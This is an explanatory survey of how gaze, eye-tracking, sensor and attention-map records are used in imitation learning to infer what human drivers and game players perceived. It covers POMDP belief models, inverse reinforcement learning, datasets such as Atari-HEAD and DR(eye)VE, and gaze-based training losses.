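# Gaze, attention and sensor records as evidence of what demonstrators perceived

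## Why does a learner need to know what the demonstrator saw?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it, instead of from rules written by an engineer. The recordings are called demonstrations, the person performing the skill is the demonstrator, and the algorithm that learns from the recordings is the learner. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the earliest successes. In this 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, a small neural network learned to drive a vehicle from camera images. Demonstrations usually record what the demonstrator did but seldom what she saw while doing it. Some researchers now try to fill this gap by logging her view, eye movements or attention, mostly in video games, driving and the remote control of robots.

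Suppose a driver brakes beside a parked van. She may have seen feet beneath it and expected someone to step out, or she may just like to drive slowly near vans. A log of the car's position and speed fits both explanations, even if it also includes the van's position. The difference matters only when a machine trained on the log drives on other streets. If it has learned to slow down near vans, it will do so even when nobody is behind them, and it won't respond to feet under a bus.

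### Copying the action or inferring the aim

Osa and colleagues divide imitation learning by whether the learner tries to learn a policy or a reward. A policy maps situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A reward is a function that scores situations or actions and represents what the demonstrator is trying to achieve.

Behaviour cloning learns a policy directly. The learner trains on pairs of recorded input and recorded action until it can predict the action from the input, without modelling the demonstrator's aims. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward that would make the recorded behaviour sensible, and a planner can then compute a policy from that reward. Osa and colleagues advise choosing whichever gives the more compact description of the behaviour, which is often the direct mapping for a reflex and the goal for long-range planning.

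Both methods go wrong with the van. A clone learns to treat the van itself as a cue for braking, which is called causal confusion (relying on a feature that predicts the demonstrator's action without causing it). IRL infers a preference for low speed near vans. The IRL error is arguably worse, because a learned reward is meant to be used in situations that the demonstrations never covered. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with its older counterpart in economics, explains that rewards which imply identical behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour when the same actions have different effects.

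IRL also assumes that the demonstrator acts sensibly, and what is sensible depends on the information she has. A learner that does not know what the driver knew cannot judge which goal made her braking sensible.

### From the world to the action

Four links connect the street to the brake pedal.

- The state is how things actually stand: a person is behind the van.
- The observation is the information about the state that reaches the driver at a given moment: two shoes in the gap between the van and the road.
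- The belief is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possible states, given what she expected beforehand and everything she has taken in so far: probably someone there, probably about to cross.
- The action is what she does, given her belief and her reward: she brakes, because she minds hitting people more than she minds losing a few seconds.

What a driver sees does not determine what she believes. A second driver might see the same shoes, take them for those of a mechanic at work, and keep her speed. A third might brake without seeing any shoes because the van is outside a school. In *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Lim and colleagues (2023) built a model meant to let a robot infer both what a human sees and what she believes.

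The standard mathematical frame for the chain is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends the plain Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action turns one state into another, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. In the plain version the agent sees the state. In a POMDP it receives only an observation, and the model adds the probability of each observation. In one line:

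(S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ)

Here S is the set of states, A the actions, T the transition probabilities, R the reward, Ω the possible observations, O the observation probabilities and γ the discount factor. An ideal reasoner who holds belief b, takes action a and then receives observation o would move to a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right gives the probability of each new state s′ before the observation. The factor O then raises the probability of states that would have made the observation likely and lowers the probability of the rest. People don't update their beliefs this exactly, but the formula shows why the learner's task is difficult. The learner has to infer R from the actions, which depend on both R and b, and b depends on every observation so far and on the driver's initial belief.

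A sensor record (a log of the view available to the demonstrator) and a gaze record (a time-stamped log of where her eyes pointed) both give evidence about o, but neither contains b.

Drivers also choose where to look. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers an agent that incurs a penalty for acquiring information and decides how much to acquire. An analyst then has to infer that penalty along with the agent's aims, and gets a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

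### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

In the van story as told so far, the driver has information that the log lacks. Suppose the log covers a year of her driving. She brakes beside some vans and not others, depending on what she sees beneath them. To a learner without the feet, these are identical situations followed by different actions. *PriPG-RL* (2026), a paper on training robots with a better-informed planner as teacher, uses the term state aliasing for this, and points out that no policy which reacts to the current observation alone can reproduce the teacher's choices there. (Memory might help. A learner that had filmed someone walking behind the van ten seconds earlier would be better placed.)

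IRL has to explain the variation in the demonstrator's speed near vans. With only position and speed data, it would naturally infer a moderate preference for going slowly near vans and a lot of carelessness. Economists who estimate preferences from choices have a more charitable convention. As Rawat and Rust describe it, they assume that the person chooses deterministically based on things the analyst cannot see, and that her choices look random only from outside.

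*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, conventional IRL may infer that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly, when every doctor chose well. The paper distinguishes such missing observations from ordinary partial observability, in which neither the doctor nor the analyst can see the relevant fact. If nobody could have detected the person behind the van, the driver acted without that information too, so its absence from the log does not mislead IRL.

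Their paper also tries to measure how much of the demonstrator's information is missing from the record. The method fits one shared reward to all the recorded behaviour and freezes it. For each run, it then looks for the smallest extra reward term that would make the demonstrator's actions look optimal. Large extra terms suggest that she acted on a lot of information that wasn't recorded.

In a simulated navigation task, the demonstrator turned left or right at a fork according to a hidden variable, while the learner saw only position. Conventional IRL matched her actions almost perfectly elsewhere, but only 67.9% of the time at the fork. Adding the extra terms raised that figure to 99.6%, though this is less impressive than it sounds because the method fits each term to the same actions it then explains. The sizes of the terms are better evidence, averaging 1.2 and 1.1 in two tasks where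 a single hidden bit governed the behaviour, and 2.7 in a task with two independent bits.

The same measurement on real intensive-care records gave 13.66 when the learner had only the time of each decision and 5.63 when it had every recorded variable, so much remained unexplained even with the full record. Benac and colleagues are inclined to think that clinicians were using bedside impressions that nobody entered in a database. The clinicians may also have disagreed with one another or made mistakes. The method assumes near-optimal experts, so it cannot distinguish a missing observation from an error. It also does not identify the missing information.

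### When the learner's sensors hold more than the demonstrator noticed

Adding a roof-mounted sensor to the car can lead the learner to a worse conclusion. If the sensor registers the feet under the van while the driver is checking her mirror, and she passes at full speed, the log will contain a pedestrian and a car that did not slow down. A learner that assumes she acted sensibly on everything in the log will then infer that she cares little about pedestrians, even though she would have braked if she had seen the feet.

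Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues (2006), in *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations*, built a robot to cope with mismatches between what the teacher sees and what the robot sees. Leonardo, a humanoid at the MIT Media Lab, faced a human teacher across a table with four coloured buttons. Barriers hid the two blue ones from the teacher but not from the robot. The teacher wanted to convey "turn all the buttons on" and pressed the buttons she could see. Judged only from the robot's view, which included two buttons that stayed off, the best hypothesis was to press only the buttons that both could see.

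Leonardo avoided the error by running two copies of its belief system. One processed everything the robot sensed. The other modeled the teacher's beliefs, processing only what lay within a cone projected from her position and orientation, except what a known barrier blocked. This second copy kept its own memory, so it could represent outdated beliefs. If a lit button moved behind a barrier and then went dark, the robot's copy recorded it as off while the teacher's copy still recorded it as on. When the two copies produced different goals for the button task, the robot pointed at a hidden blue button with a questioning expression. The teacher removed the barrier and confirmed that the button was part of the task.

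This is one scripted scene with four buttons, and Breazeal and colleagues acknowledge how simple it is. It also generously assumes that whatever falls inside the teacher's cone of vision enters her beliefs. The driver checking her mirror shows why that can fail, because the van was in front of her the whole time. Leonardo could also ask the teacher questions, which a learner working from a year-old driving log cannot do.

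The mismatches need different fixes. Adding sensors to the car helps when the driver knew something that the log lacks. But when the log contains something she missed, more sensors make the problem worse unless the log also marks what she missed, because each new channel adds facts that the learner can wrongly assume she knew. Both problems can occur in the same second if she sees the feet but overlooks a cyclist that the roof sensor recorded.

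### Three different things a record might improve

If someone adds the driver's gaze to the log and reports that it helped, they could mean that the trained policy drives better, that fewer reward functions remain compatible with the data, or that the learner can now tell what the driver believed. Success at one of these does not imply success at another.

Policy performance is the easiest to measure, by running the policy and counting points or crashes. A learner can perform well without knowing what the demonstrator perceived. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an example with a driver who looks ahead and hears horns, and an imitator that has cameras but no microphone. Three yes-or-no variables describe the traffic ahead, behind and to the side. The horn sounds when an odd number of them are "yes", and the right action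 is to follow the horn. With cameras on all three, the imitator can infer from the images when the horn is sounding, and its average reward equals the driver's perfect 1. Without the side camera, every possible policy averages 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

The odd-number rule makes this a worst case, since two of the three variables reveal nothing about the horn. Real traffic is less extreme. But in the example with full cameras, the imitator matches the driver exactly even though nothing in its policy represents hearing. Kumor and colleagues also give a general test, which concerns only performance. It uses a diagram of what causes what to determine whether the variables available to an imitator are enough to match the demonstrator's performance.

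Recovering a demonstrator's reward requires more information. A reward is identifiable if enough data would pin it down, apart from differences agreed not to matter, such as the units of the scale. Behaviour alone is far from enough. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in a problem with ten states and two actions, covering the rewards, the discount factor and the demonstrator's beliefs about how actions change the world. Complete knowledge of her policy supplies only ten numbers. Their count also assumes that she can see the current state, so uncertainty about hidden parts of it, such as what is behind a van, adds to the problem. To show that a record of what she perceived helps identify the reward, an experimenter needs a case where the true reward is known, or a changed environment in which the rival rewards predict different behaviour, rather than just a higher score on the original task.

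Inferring a demonstrator's beliefs requires a separate check, such as asking the driver what she thought was there, or staging the scene so that the experimenter controls what she could know. Inferring beliefs is much easier when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes a reward of one for winning the game and zero for losing it. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, researchers can then infer what the servers believed about their chances from the direction of their serves. The learner can't do this with the driver beside the van, because her reward is what it is trying to find.

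Most experiments with gaze and sensor records report policy performance. Few test whether the learner recovered the reward or the belief.

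## What do sensor, gaze and attention records capture?

For a driver to realize that someone is behind a van, the person's feet have to be visible from her seat, she has to look at them or catch them in the corner of her eye, she has to notice them, and she has to conclude that someone is there. Information can be lost at each step. A sensor record shows what was available to see, and a gaze record shows what she looked at. Neither shows what she noticed, though a record of her pressing a button when she notices a hazard comes close. Researchers have to infer what she believed. Attention maps, which mark the regions of an image that somebody attended to, are harder to place in this sequence because that person is often not the demonstrator.

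### What was available to see

Video games are the easiest setting for a sensor record, since nearly everything the player learns comes from the screen and the software can save every frame. The saved frames may still contain less than the player saw. For *GABRIL*, a paper on using gaze to help train imitators, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) let people play Atari games at full-screen resolution but saved the frames in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. If a player tells two objects apart by colour, she is acting on information that the saved frames lack.

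Establishing what the player saw takes more work in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies on a large map. "Fog of war" hides enemy units unless they are within sight of the player's own. The screen also shows in detail only the part of the map under the player's movable camera, and reduces the rest to a coarse minimap. A replay can reveal what the fog hid, which is one reason professionals study replays. A learner trained on the full replay would have data on ambushes that were hidden from the player, much as the car's roof sensor registered feet that the driver missed.

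Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 800,000 human games of *StarCraft II* with the fog of war on, so the input left out whatever the game hid from the player. Given a single frame of one player's view, their best network predicted the winner 64% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. They point out that an opponent who had secretly built the right army could mislead the network. That army could also mislead a human player, but she would remember what her scouts saw a minute earlier, which a single frame does not contain.

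*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) turned 1.4 million games into 2.8 million training episodes, one for each side of each game. At each step, the learner receives a list of the player's units, the enemy units within the player's vision, and the last known state of enemy buildings. The interface withholds some details of enemy units outside the camera's view.

Neither version matches the player's screen exactly. Vinyals and colleagues drew the map from directly overhead, while the real game uses a perspective camera, so their picture covers slightly more ground at the front and slightly less at the back. Mathieu and colleagues use a list of up to 512 entries, all equally legible, whereas a person has to pick units out of a crowded battle. Even a perfect copy of the screen would only set an upper limit on what the player saw at that moment.

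Cars are harder. A driver turns her head, checks her mirrors and leans forward to see past a pillar, while the cameras on the car stay put. For the DR(eye)VE project, Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, put one camera on the roof of the car and another in a pair of glasses that the driver wore. The roof camera had a much wider field of view, wide enough to include things she glanced at beyond the edge of the glasses' picture. But it sat above her head, so it could film things that a parked car hid from her, and it did not film her mirrors or dashboard. (People who steer a robot through its own cameras largely avoid this problem, because the video feed is their view.)

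### Hiding everything else

Researchers can find out what somebody looked at by hiding everything else. In Mouselab, a technique from decision-making research, the participant faces a grid of closed boxes on a screen. Someone choosing between flats might move the cursor onto one box to reveal a rent and onto another to reveal a noise level. Each box closes when the cursor leaves it. The software logs which boxes she opened, in what order and for how long. If she never opened the noise boxes, she chose without knowing the noise levels.

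John Senders applied a similar idea to driving in the 1960s. In his occlusion method, a device blocks the driver's view of the road except for brief glimpses, which she can request. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a survey of more than 175 behavioural studies, describes similar equipment from before eye trackers were easy to obtain, including a helmet with a translucent shield that came down to control what the driver could see.

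Unlike gaze records, these methods give good evidence of what a person did not see. Someone whose eyes never pointed at a cyclist may still have noticed the cyclist in peripheral vision, but nobody can read what is in a box without opening it. The timing of requests is informative too. If a driver waits two seconds before requesting another glimpse on an empty road but half a second on a busy one, she is presumably becoming unsure of what lies ahead much faster on the busy road.

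A glimpse through the shield is less precise evidence than an opened box, because the whole road appears at once and the log does not show which part the driver looked at. Both methods also change the behaviour under study. Opening a box takes effort, so people may settle for less information than they would have read from an open page, and people probably don't drive normally behind a shield that keeps closing.

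StarCraft players face a mild version of the same restriction, since they have to move the camera to see anything in detail. Camera moves were the most common action in the games that Vinyals and colleagues used, making up 43% of the total. Even without an eye tracker, a log of these moves shows which parts of the map a player chose to inspect.

### Where the eyes pointed

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film it. Software locates the pupil and the reflection of the light on the cornea, whose relative positions change as the eye turns. During calibration, the person looks at a series of known points on the screen, and the software fits a mapping from these relative positions to screen position. For *Atari-HEAD*, a dataset of people playing Atari games, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) calibrated on 16 points before each session and had the players look at the same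 points again afterwards. The average error was 0.40 degrees of visual angle, or about half a centimetre on the screen.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos give a typical accuracy of 0.25 to 0.5 degrees for the better eye trackers in good conditions, and up to 1 degree for remote trackers, which watch the eyes from a dashboard or the base of a monitor. The fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, covers about 2 degrees. Glare, sunglasses and large turns of the eye make tracking harder on real roads. Some studies in their survey report errors of up to 3 degrees, and others lost between 10% and 50% of their data. At thirty metres, half a degree is 26 centimetres and 3 degrees is about 1.6 metres, enough to shift a recorded look from the feet under the van to the pavement beside it.

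An eye tracker's sampling rate sets its precision in time. A 50 Hz tracker takes a reading every 20 milliseconds, and a 1000 Hz tracker takes one every millisecond. The slower rate is enough to tell which object someone looked at, but not to measure how fast their eyes moved.

A raw gaze log is a list of times and coordinates. Researchers usually extract the fixations, the pauses in which people take in detail, and discard the saccades, the quick jumps between them. Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, put a typical fixation at 100 to 500 milliseconds, with some as short as 30, and a saccade at 20 to 200. These ranges overlap, so duration alone can't separate the two. Saran and colleagues recorded people showing a robot how to pour pasta from cups into bowls. They first removed the samples in which the gaze was moving very fast.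 They then checked the colours within 100 pixels of each remaining gaze point and assigned the gaze to the object whose colour filled most of that circle. This worked because the objects had very different colours. They counted a fixation if the gaze stayed on one object for more than 100 milliseconds.

The 100-millisecond minimum is a convention. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that driving studies used minimums from 50 to 333 milliseconds, often without giving a reason, and that the limit on how far the gaze may move within one fixation ranged from 0.5 to 5 degrees. A driver's 150-millisecond look at the pedestrian's feet would count as a fixation in only some of these studies. If a learner treats fixations as a list of what the driver knew, whether it infers that she knew about the pedestrian depends on the minimum chosen. Moving scenes make this worse, because an eye that follows a cyclist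 never rests in one place, and many fixation detectors handle such tracking movements badly. The object rule that Saran and colleagues used should handle them better, because the gaze stays on the object it follows.

Someone also has to decide which object a gaze point belongs to. Deng, Yang and Bian (2026) point out in *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* that a coordinate can land on a truck's wheel when the driver is attending to the truck, or in the gap between two cars. They compared five automatic methods for naming the object at a point in a street photograph, and the best two had macro F1 scores above 0.84, where 1 is perfect. However, annotators simulated plausible gaze by placing the 1,355 test points on objects of interest by hand. Real gaze points include tracker error and would fall on edges and in gaps more often,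 so the methods would probably do worse on them.

### From gaze points to a gaze mask

A learner that works with images needs the gaze in a form it can lay over an image. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore build a gaze mask for each frame i, by placing a blurred spot at every gaze point from the surrounding frames and adding the spots together:

ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N([xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ], γ² β^(−2|j|) I), with j running from −k to k

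Here j is the number of frames from the current one, negative for the past and positive for the future. N is a two-dimensional Gaussian, a spot that is brightest at the gaze point (x, y) and fades with distance. The identity matrix I makes the spot round, and γ is the width of the current frame's spot. Both α and β are below 1, so α dims the spots from frames further from the current one and β widens them. A last step rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1.

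For the Atari games, α is 0.7, β is 0.99 and γ is 15. A gaze point from five frames away has a weight of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and its spot is only 5% wider than the current one. The games ran at 10 to 20 frames per second, so five frames last between a quarter and half a second. For driving, α is 0.8, β is 0.99 and γ is 30, which gives more weight to gaze from earlier and later frames.

A player of Seaquest, a game with sharks to shoot and divers to rescue, might look at a shark from two frames before the present until two frames after it. Her eyes might then be in mid-jump for one frame and rest on a diver for the next five. The weights on the shark add up to 0.49 + 0.7 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 3.38. The mid-jump point gets 0.34, and the diver gets 0.67 in total. If the spots don't overlap, and ignoring the small effect of β, the finished mask has a brightness of 1 at the shark, 0.2 at the diver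 and 0.1 at the mid-jump point. Fixations are brighter because their spots add up in one place, so the method needs no separate fixation detector.

But at frame i the player has not yet looked at the diver. Banayeeanzade and colleagues include future gaze because eyes tend to land on things that are about to matter, and because training happens after the recording is complete. They include past gaze as a stand-in for visual memory. Both choices make sense for training a policy. As evidence of what the player had seen by frame i, though, the mask is worse than the log it came from. The formula gives the same weight to a look two frames ago as to one two frames ahead, so nobody can tell from the finished mask whether she had already seen the diver. (She may have half noticed it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos say that covert attention, which means attending to something without looking at it, plays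 a part in planning the next eye movement.)

The spots are also large. If γ is in pixels of the saved image, as the mask's size suggests, one standard deviation is nearly a fifth of the image's width, which is more than the fovea covers. The mask can therefore highlight several objects when the player saw only one of them sharply.

For DR(eye)VE, Palazzi and colleagues collect the gaze points from one second of video centred on the current frame, so they too use gaze recorded after that frame. They shift each point to allow for the car's movement, then keep the brightest spot at every pixel instead of adding the spots up. Two quick glances at a traffic light therefore stay as bright as a long stare down the road, while a sum would make them much fainter than the stare. Keeping the brightest spot seems better for studying what the driver knew, since a glance can be enough to learn that a light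 is red.

### Whose eyes, and when

| Dataset | Whose eyes | What they were doing | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-HEAD, by Zhang and colleagues | Four amateur players | Playing 20 games that paused for each action | 117 hours |
| Atari set by Banayeeanzade and colleagues | The players | Playing 15 games without pauses | 1,160 minutes |
| CARLA set by Banayeeanzade and colleagues | The drivers | Driving in a simulator | 71 minutes |
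| DR(eye)VE, by Palazzi and colleagues | Eight drivers | Driving on real roads | About 6 hours |
| Berkeley DeepDrive Attention, by Xia and colleagues | 45 laboratory viewers | Watching other people's dashcam clips | 3.5 hours of video |

Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second, and people need about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Breakout in which the player moved left 287 milliseconds after the frame that prompted the move. A log that pairs each action with the picture on screen at the time would attach that move to a picture 17 frames too late. In Atari-HEAD, the game therefore stops at every frame until the player presses a key. This is close to ideal for working out what a player had seen when she acted, because she does all her looking at a frame before she acts on it. In Frostbite, one simple frame took a player a single fixation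 and 217 milliseconds, and a complicated one took several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds.

The pause seems to have mattered less often than this suggests. Players could also hold a key down to run the game at 20 frames per second, or 50 milliseconds per frame. The dataset contains 7.9 million actions in 117 hours, an average of 53 milliseconds per action, so players must have let the game run at that speed most of the time, with only about seven hours spent on extra thinking. At that speed, a reaction time of 250 milliseconds spans five frames, so much of the data probably still has a smaller version of the mismatch.

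The pause was also meant to reduce mistakes caused by not noticing things. In Freeway at full speed, one player was looking at a red car 205 milliseconds before a pink car hit her chicken. Reducing such mistakes improves the demonstrations but makes them a less natural sample of what players overlook.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded a new Atari dataset because imitators trained on Atari-HEAD did poorly in preliminary tests, leading them to suspect that its players were not good enough. Their eye tracker sat under the monitor. They also recorded a driving dataset in the CARLA simulator, with 20 demonstrations of each of ten tasks that seemed likely to cause causal confusion. In both datasets, they discarded any episode in which the demonstrator was distracted or performed badly. This makes sense for training a policy, but it removes the episodes in which the demonstrator was most likely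 to have missed something on the screen.

The DR(eye)VE drivers wore eye-tracking glasses in town, in the country and on motorways, by day and by night. Software matched visual features between the glasses' video and the roof camera's to map each gaze point onto the roof camera's view. Drivers mostly look towards the point where the road disappears, so Palazzi and colleagues had annotators label the one fifth of the frames in which the driver looked elsewhere. The labels were gaze that served a manoeuvre, inattentive gaze (at an advertisement, for example), measurement errors, and "subjective" gaze, such as a look at a road sign that someone who often drove that road would ignore. The subjective label is unusual because it takes account of what the driver already knew. But the annotators were guessing from video, and *CoCAtt* (2021), which introduces a competing dataset, objects that such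 labels do not directly correspond to the driver's internal state.

Six hours of ordinary driving contain few emergencies, so for *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017) selected 1,232 dashcam clips of about ten seconds, each containing a braking event. People watched the clips in a laboratory at Berkeley, imagining that they were driving instructors in the passenger seat, and pressed the space bar whenever they would have corrected or warned the student. At least four people watched each clip, and the researchers pooled their gaze into one attention map per frame, but nobody recorded the eyes of the drivers who braked. The key presses are better evidence than gaze of what a viewer perceived, since they mark the moments when the viewer judged something to be dangerous.

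### Maps from onlookers and models

Xia and colleagues argue that pooled gaze is better than the driver's own in some respects. A driver can attend to several things while looking at only one, and she also looks at irrelevant things such as trees and buildings. Averaging over several viewers captures the other important objects and reduces the influence of the irrelevant ones. Other researchers adopted the approach for events too rare or dangerous to record in a car. *DADA-2000* (2019) used it for 2,000 videos of accidents, and *MEDIRL* (2019) used it for rear-end collisions.

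Xia and colleagues had laboratory viewers watch 200 clips from DR(eye)VE, which also recorded the real driver's gaze. The viewers' gaze maps covered more of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the driver's did. Online judges saw both maps and chose the one closer to where a good driver would look. They picked the laboratory map in 71% of 736 trials.

However, knowing where a good driver would look doesn't establish where this driver looked. The driver who was checking her mirror missed the feet under the van, but four alert viewers watching the same footage might all look at them. A learner that treated their pooled gaze map as hers would wrongly conclude that she saw the feet. The looks at trees and buildings are noise to someone training a policy, but they matter here because they show what she was looking at instead of the road.

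Viewers also behave differently from drivers. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report a study in which people who controlled the vehicle scanned the scene less, looked at areas closer to the car, and reacted to hazards 1 to 1.5 seconds later than people who only watched. *CoCAtt*, whose participants drove a simulator rather than only watching, calls the Berkeley gaze data less credible for a similar reason. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, notes that a laboratory cannot fully reproduce a driver's responses in real traffic.

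Some attention maps are made without eye tracking. For SALICON, a collection of still images that Palazzi and colleagues mention, people clicked on the parts that stood out. A clicked or drawn map records a considered judgement about a picture, so it may leave out quick glances and include things the person would not have looked at under time pressure.

Models can also predict the map, and Zhang and colleagues, Palazzi and colleagues, and Xia and colleagues all trained networks on recorded gaze to do so. The Berkeley network divides each video frame into a 64-by-36 grid and outputs the probability that a driver would look at each cell. In 462 further trials, judges preferred its maps to the laboratory viewers' maps 41% of the time. Judges had preferred the real drivers' gaze to laboratory viewers' maps only 29% of the time, so their preferences are a poor guide to how well a map records what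 a driver saw.

Predicted maps are easy to produce, and they work on footage recorded without an eye tracker. Palazzi and colleagues say they aim to predict what most drivers would look at, instead of what a particular driver is looking at. Their network computes its map from the video alone, so two drivers with identical videos get identical maps, even if one saw the feet and the other was checking her mirror.

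## Does gaze help machines imitate players and drivers?

Researchers who add gaze to demonstrations mostly hope to keep the learner from relying on cues that predict the demonstrator's actions but stop being useful once the learner is in control. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera inside a car films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained by behaviour cloning can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from that light without using the road. When the network drives, it brakes if the light is on, but the light comes on only if it brakes. The network would drive better with the dashboard covered, even though it would have less information.

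Real driving networks have less obvious versions of the problem. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues studied Learning by Cheating, a published network that drives in the CARLA simulator. The network sometimes stopped at a red light, then set off when the oncoming traffic moved, although its own light was still red. To find which parts of the image governed its output, they blurred one small region at a time and measured how much the output changed. In one scene where the car was stopped at a red light, most of the influence came from the base of the traffic light.

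De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the real causes by querying the expert or by letting the learner act and observe the results. But N features allow 2ᴺ guesses about which ones matter, and as Biswas and colleagues point out, a driving image can have millions of features. Recording gaze takes less extra work, because the driver moves her eyes anyway. When she brakes for a red light, she has usually looked at it, and she has no reason to look at the brake indicator. If she glances beneath the parked van before braking, the learner can also use her gaze to find the small patch of the image that contains the feet.

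Some evidence suggests that people look where the useful information is. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran and Short, 2020) compared maps of human gaze in six Atari games with the regions that influenced the choices of agents trained from the score alone. Each game's gaze map matched the regions used by that game's agent better than those used by any other agent. This is a weak test, since a map of Breakout's paddle and ball would hardly fit the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The Breakout agent also used regions that people seldom looked at, so a gaze map can miss useful regions.

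### Getting gaze into a network

Most of the methods below start with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called activations, that show where the image matches the filter's pattern. Later layers turn these grids into an action.

In *AGIL* (attention-guided imitation learning, 2018), Zhang, Liu and colleagues used predicted gaze to change the input to the imitating network. They first trained a network to use four successive frames and the motion between them to predict where a player would look. A second network predicts the player's action through two parallel paths. One path receives the current frame, and the other receives the same frame multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the predicted gaze map, which darkens everything the player would probably not look at. The network averages the two outputs. The researchers included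 the unmasked path because players also act on things they remember but aren't looking at.

The same researchers tried using the player's real gaze to blur each frame roughly as her retina would. In Seaquest, this raised the accuracy of predicting her actions from 46.0% to 51.4%, while the predicted gaze map raised it to 61.6%. They had expected a gap like this, because a player can attend to several objects while her eyes point at one, and because recorded gaze is noisy. When the machine plays by itself, only a predicted map is available. ViSaRL, a simpler method related to AGIL, adds the gaze map to the image as an extra channel.

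*Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Bera, Goecks and colleagues, 2021) leaves the input unchanged and trains the network to predict the demonstrator's gaze as well as her actions. The method, which later papers call GRIL, uses a shared trunk with two outputs, one for joystick commands and one for gaze coordinates. Training minimises the sum of their squared errors. A feature such as the brake light helps to predict the action but not the gaze, so the second task should make the trunk rely on it less. In tests where a simulated drone had to find a yellow truck in a forest, GRIL reached the truck in 30.5% of flights, against 16.8% for the same network without the gaze task, averaged over six training runs, while collisions hardly changed.

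Gaze can also control dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Gaze-modulated dropout (GMD), which Yuying Chen and others proposed for driving in 2019, switches off units far from the estimated gaze point more often than units near it. This makes information from the dashboard unreliable during training, so the network learns to depend on the road. Bera and colleagues cite a simulated driving test by Chen's group in which GMD reduced steering-angle error on unfamiliar drives by about 24%, compared with 17% for using gaze to alter the input image. Like AGIL, GMD needs a predicted gaze map while the machine is driving.

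### Penalties for ignoring what the demonstrator looked at

Coverage-based gaze loss, or CGL, is a penalty that Saran and Short add during training. They merge the activations of the last convolutional layer into a single grid f and apply a softmax, which makes every value positive and the total equal to 1. They call the result f′. With g as the gaze map, also scaled to sum to 1, the penalty is:

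CGL(g, f′) = Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ · log[(gᵢⱼ + ε) / (f′ᵢⱼ + ε)]

Here i and j give the position in the grid, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For each frame, training minimizes

−(1 − α) log π(a | s) + α · CGL(g, f′)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the demonstrator's action a in frame s, and α sets the weight of the gaze term.

Suppose all the gaze falls in one cell. The penalty is log 2, or 0.69, if that cell has half of the network's total activation, and 4.6 if it has only 1%. So the loss is high when fixated cells get little activation, and fairly low when they get a good share, even if the rest is elsewhere. Activation elsewhere still adds to the penalty, because f′ sums to 1 and less is left for the fixated cells. The penalty reaches zero only when the two maps are identical, so Saran and Short are not quite right to describe the loss as having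 no penalty for regions the demonstrator ignored.

Biswas and colleagues use blurring instead. They make two altered copies of each driving image, one with the unfixated regions blurred and one with the fixated regions blurred. Training then pushes the network to treat the original more like the first copy than the second. A network that relied on the dashboard light would treat the original more like the second copy, because its response would change if the dashboard were blurred but not if the road were. The method does not depend on convolutional layers, and could be used with a network that receives a list of objects if some of the objects were hidden. However, the gaze map for each image covers 15 seconds of looking, so it gives little evidence of what the driver saw at the moment she acted.

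GABRIL, by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, compares the activations with the gaze mask directly. Let ψ(o) be the last layer's activations for image o. A function φ takes their absolute values, averages them across filters, applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The gaze loss over N images of M pixels each is

L_GP = (1 / NM) · Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²

and the total loss is

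L = L_BC + λ · L_GP

where gᵢ is the gaze mask for image i, the double bars squared mean the sum of squared differences over all pixels, L_BC is the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss and λ is a weight. Squaring the differences penalizes activation where the mask is dark as well as missing activation where it is bright. The demonstrator's gaze is only necessary during training, which is also true of GRIL, CGL and the blurring method.

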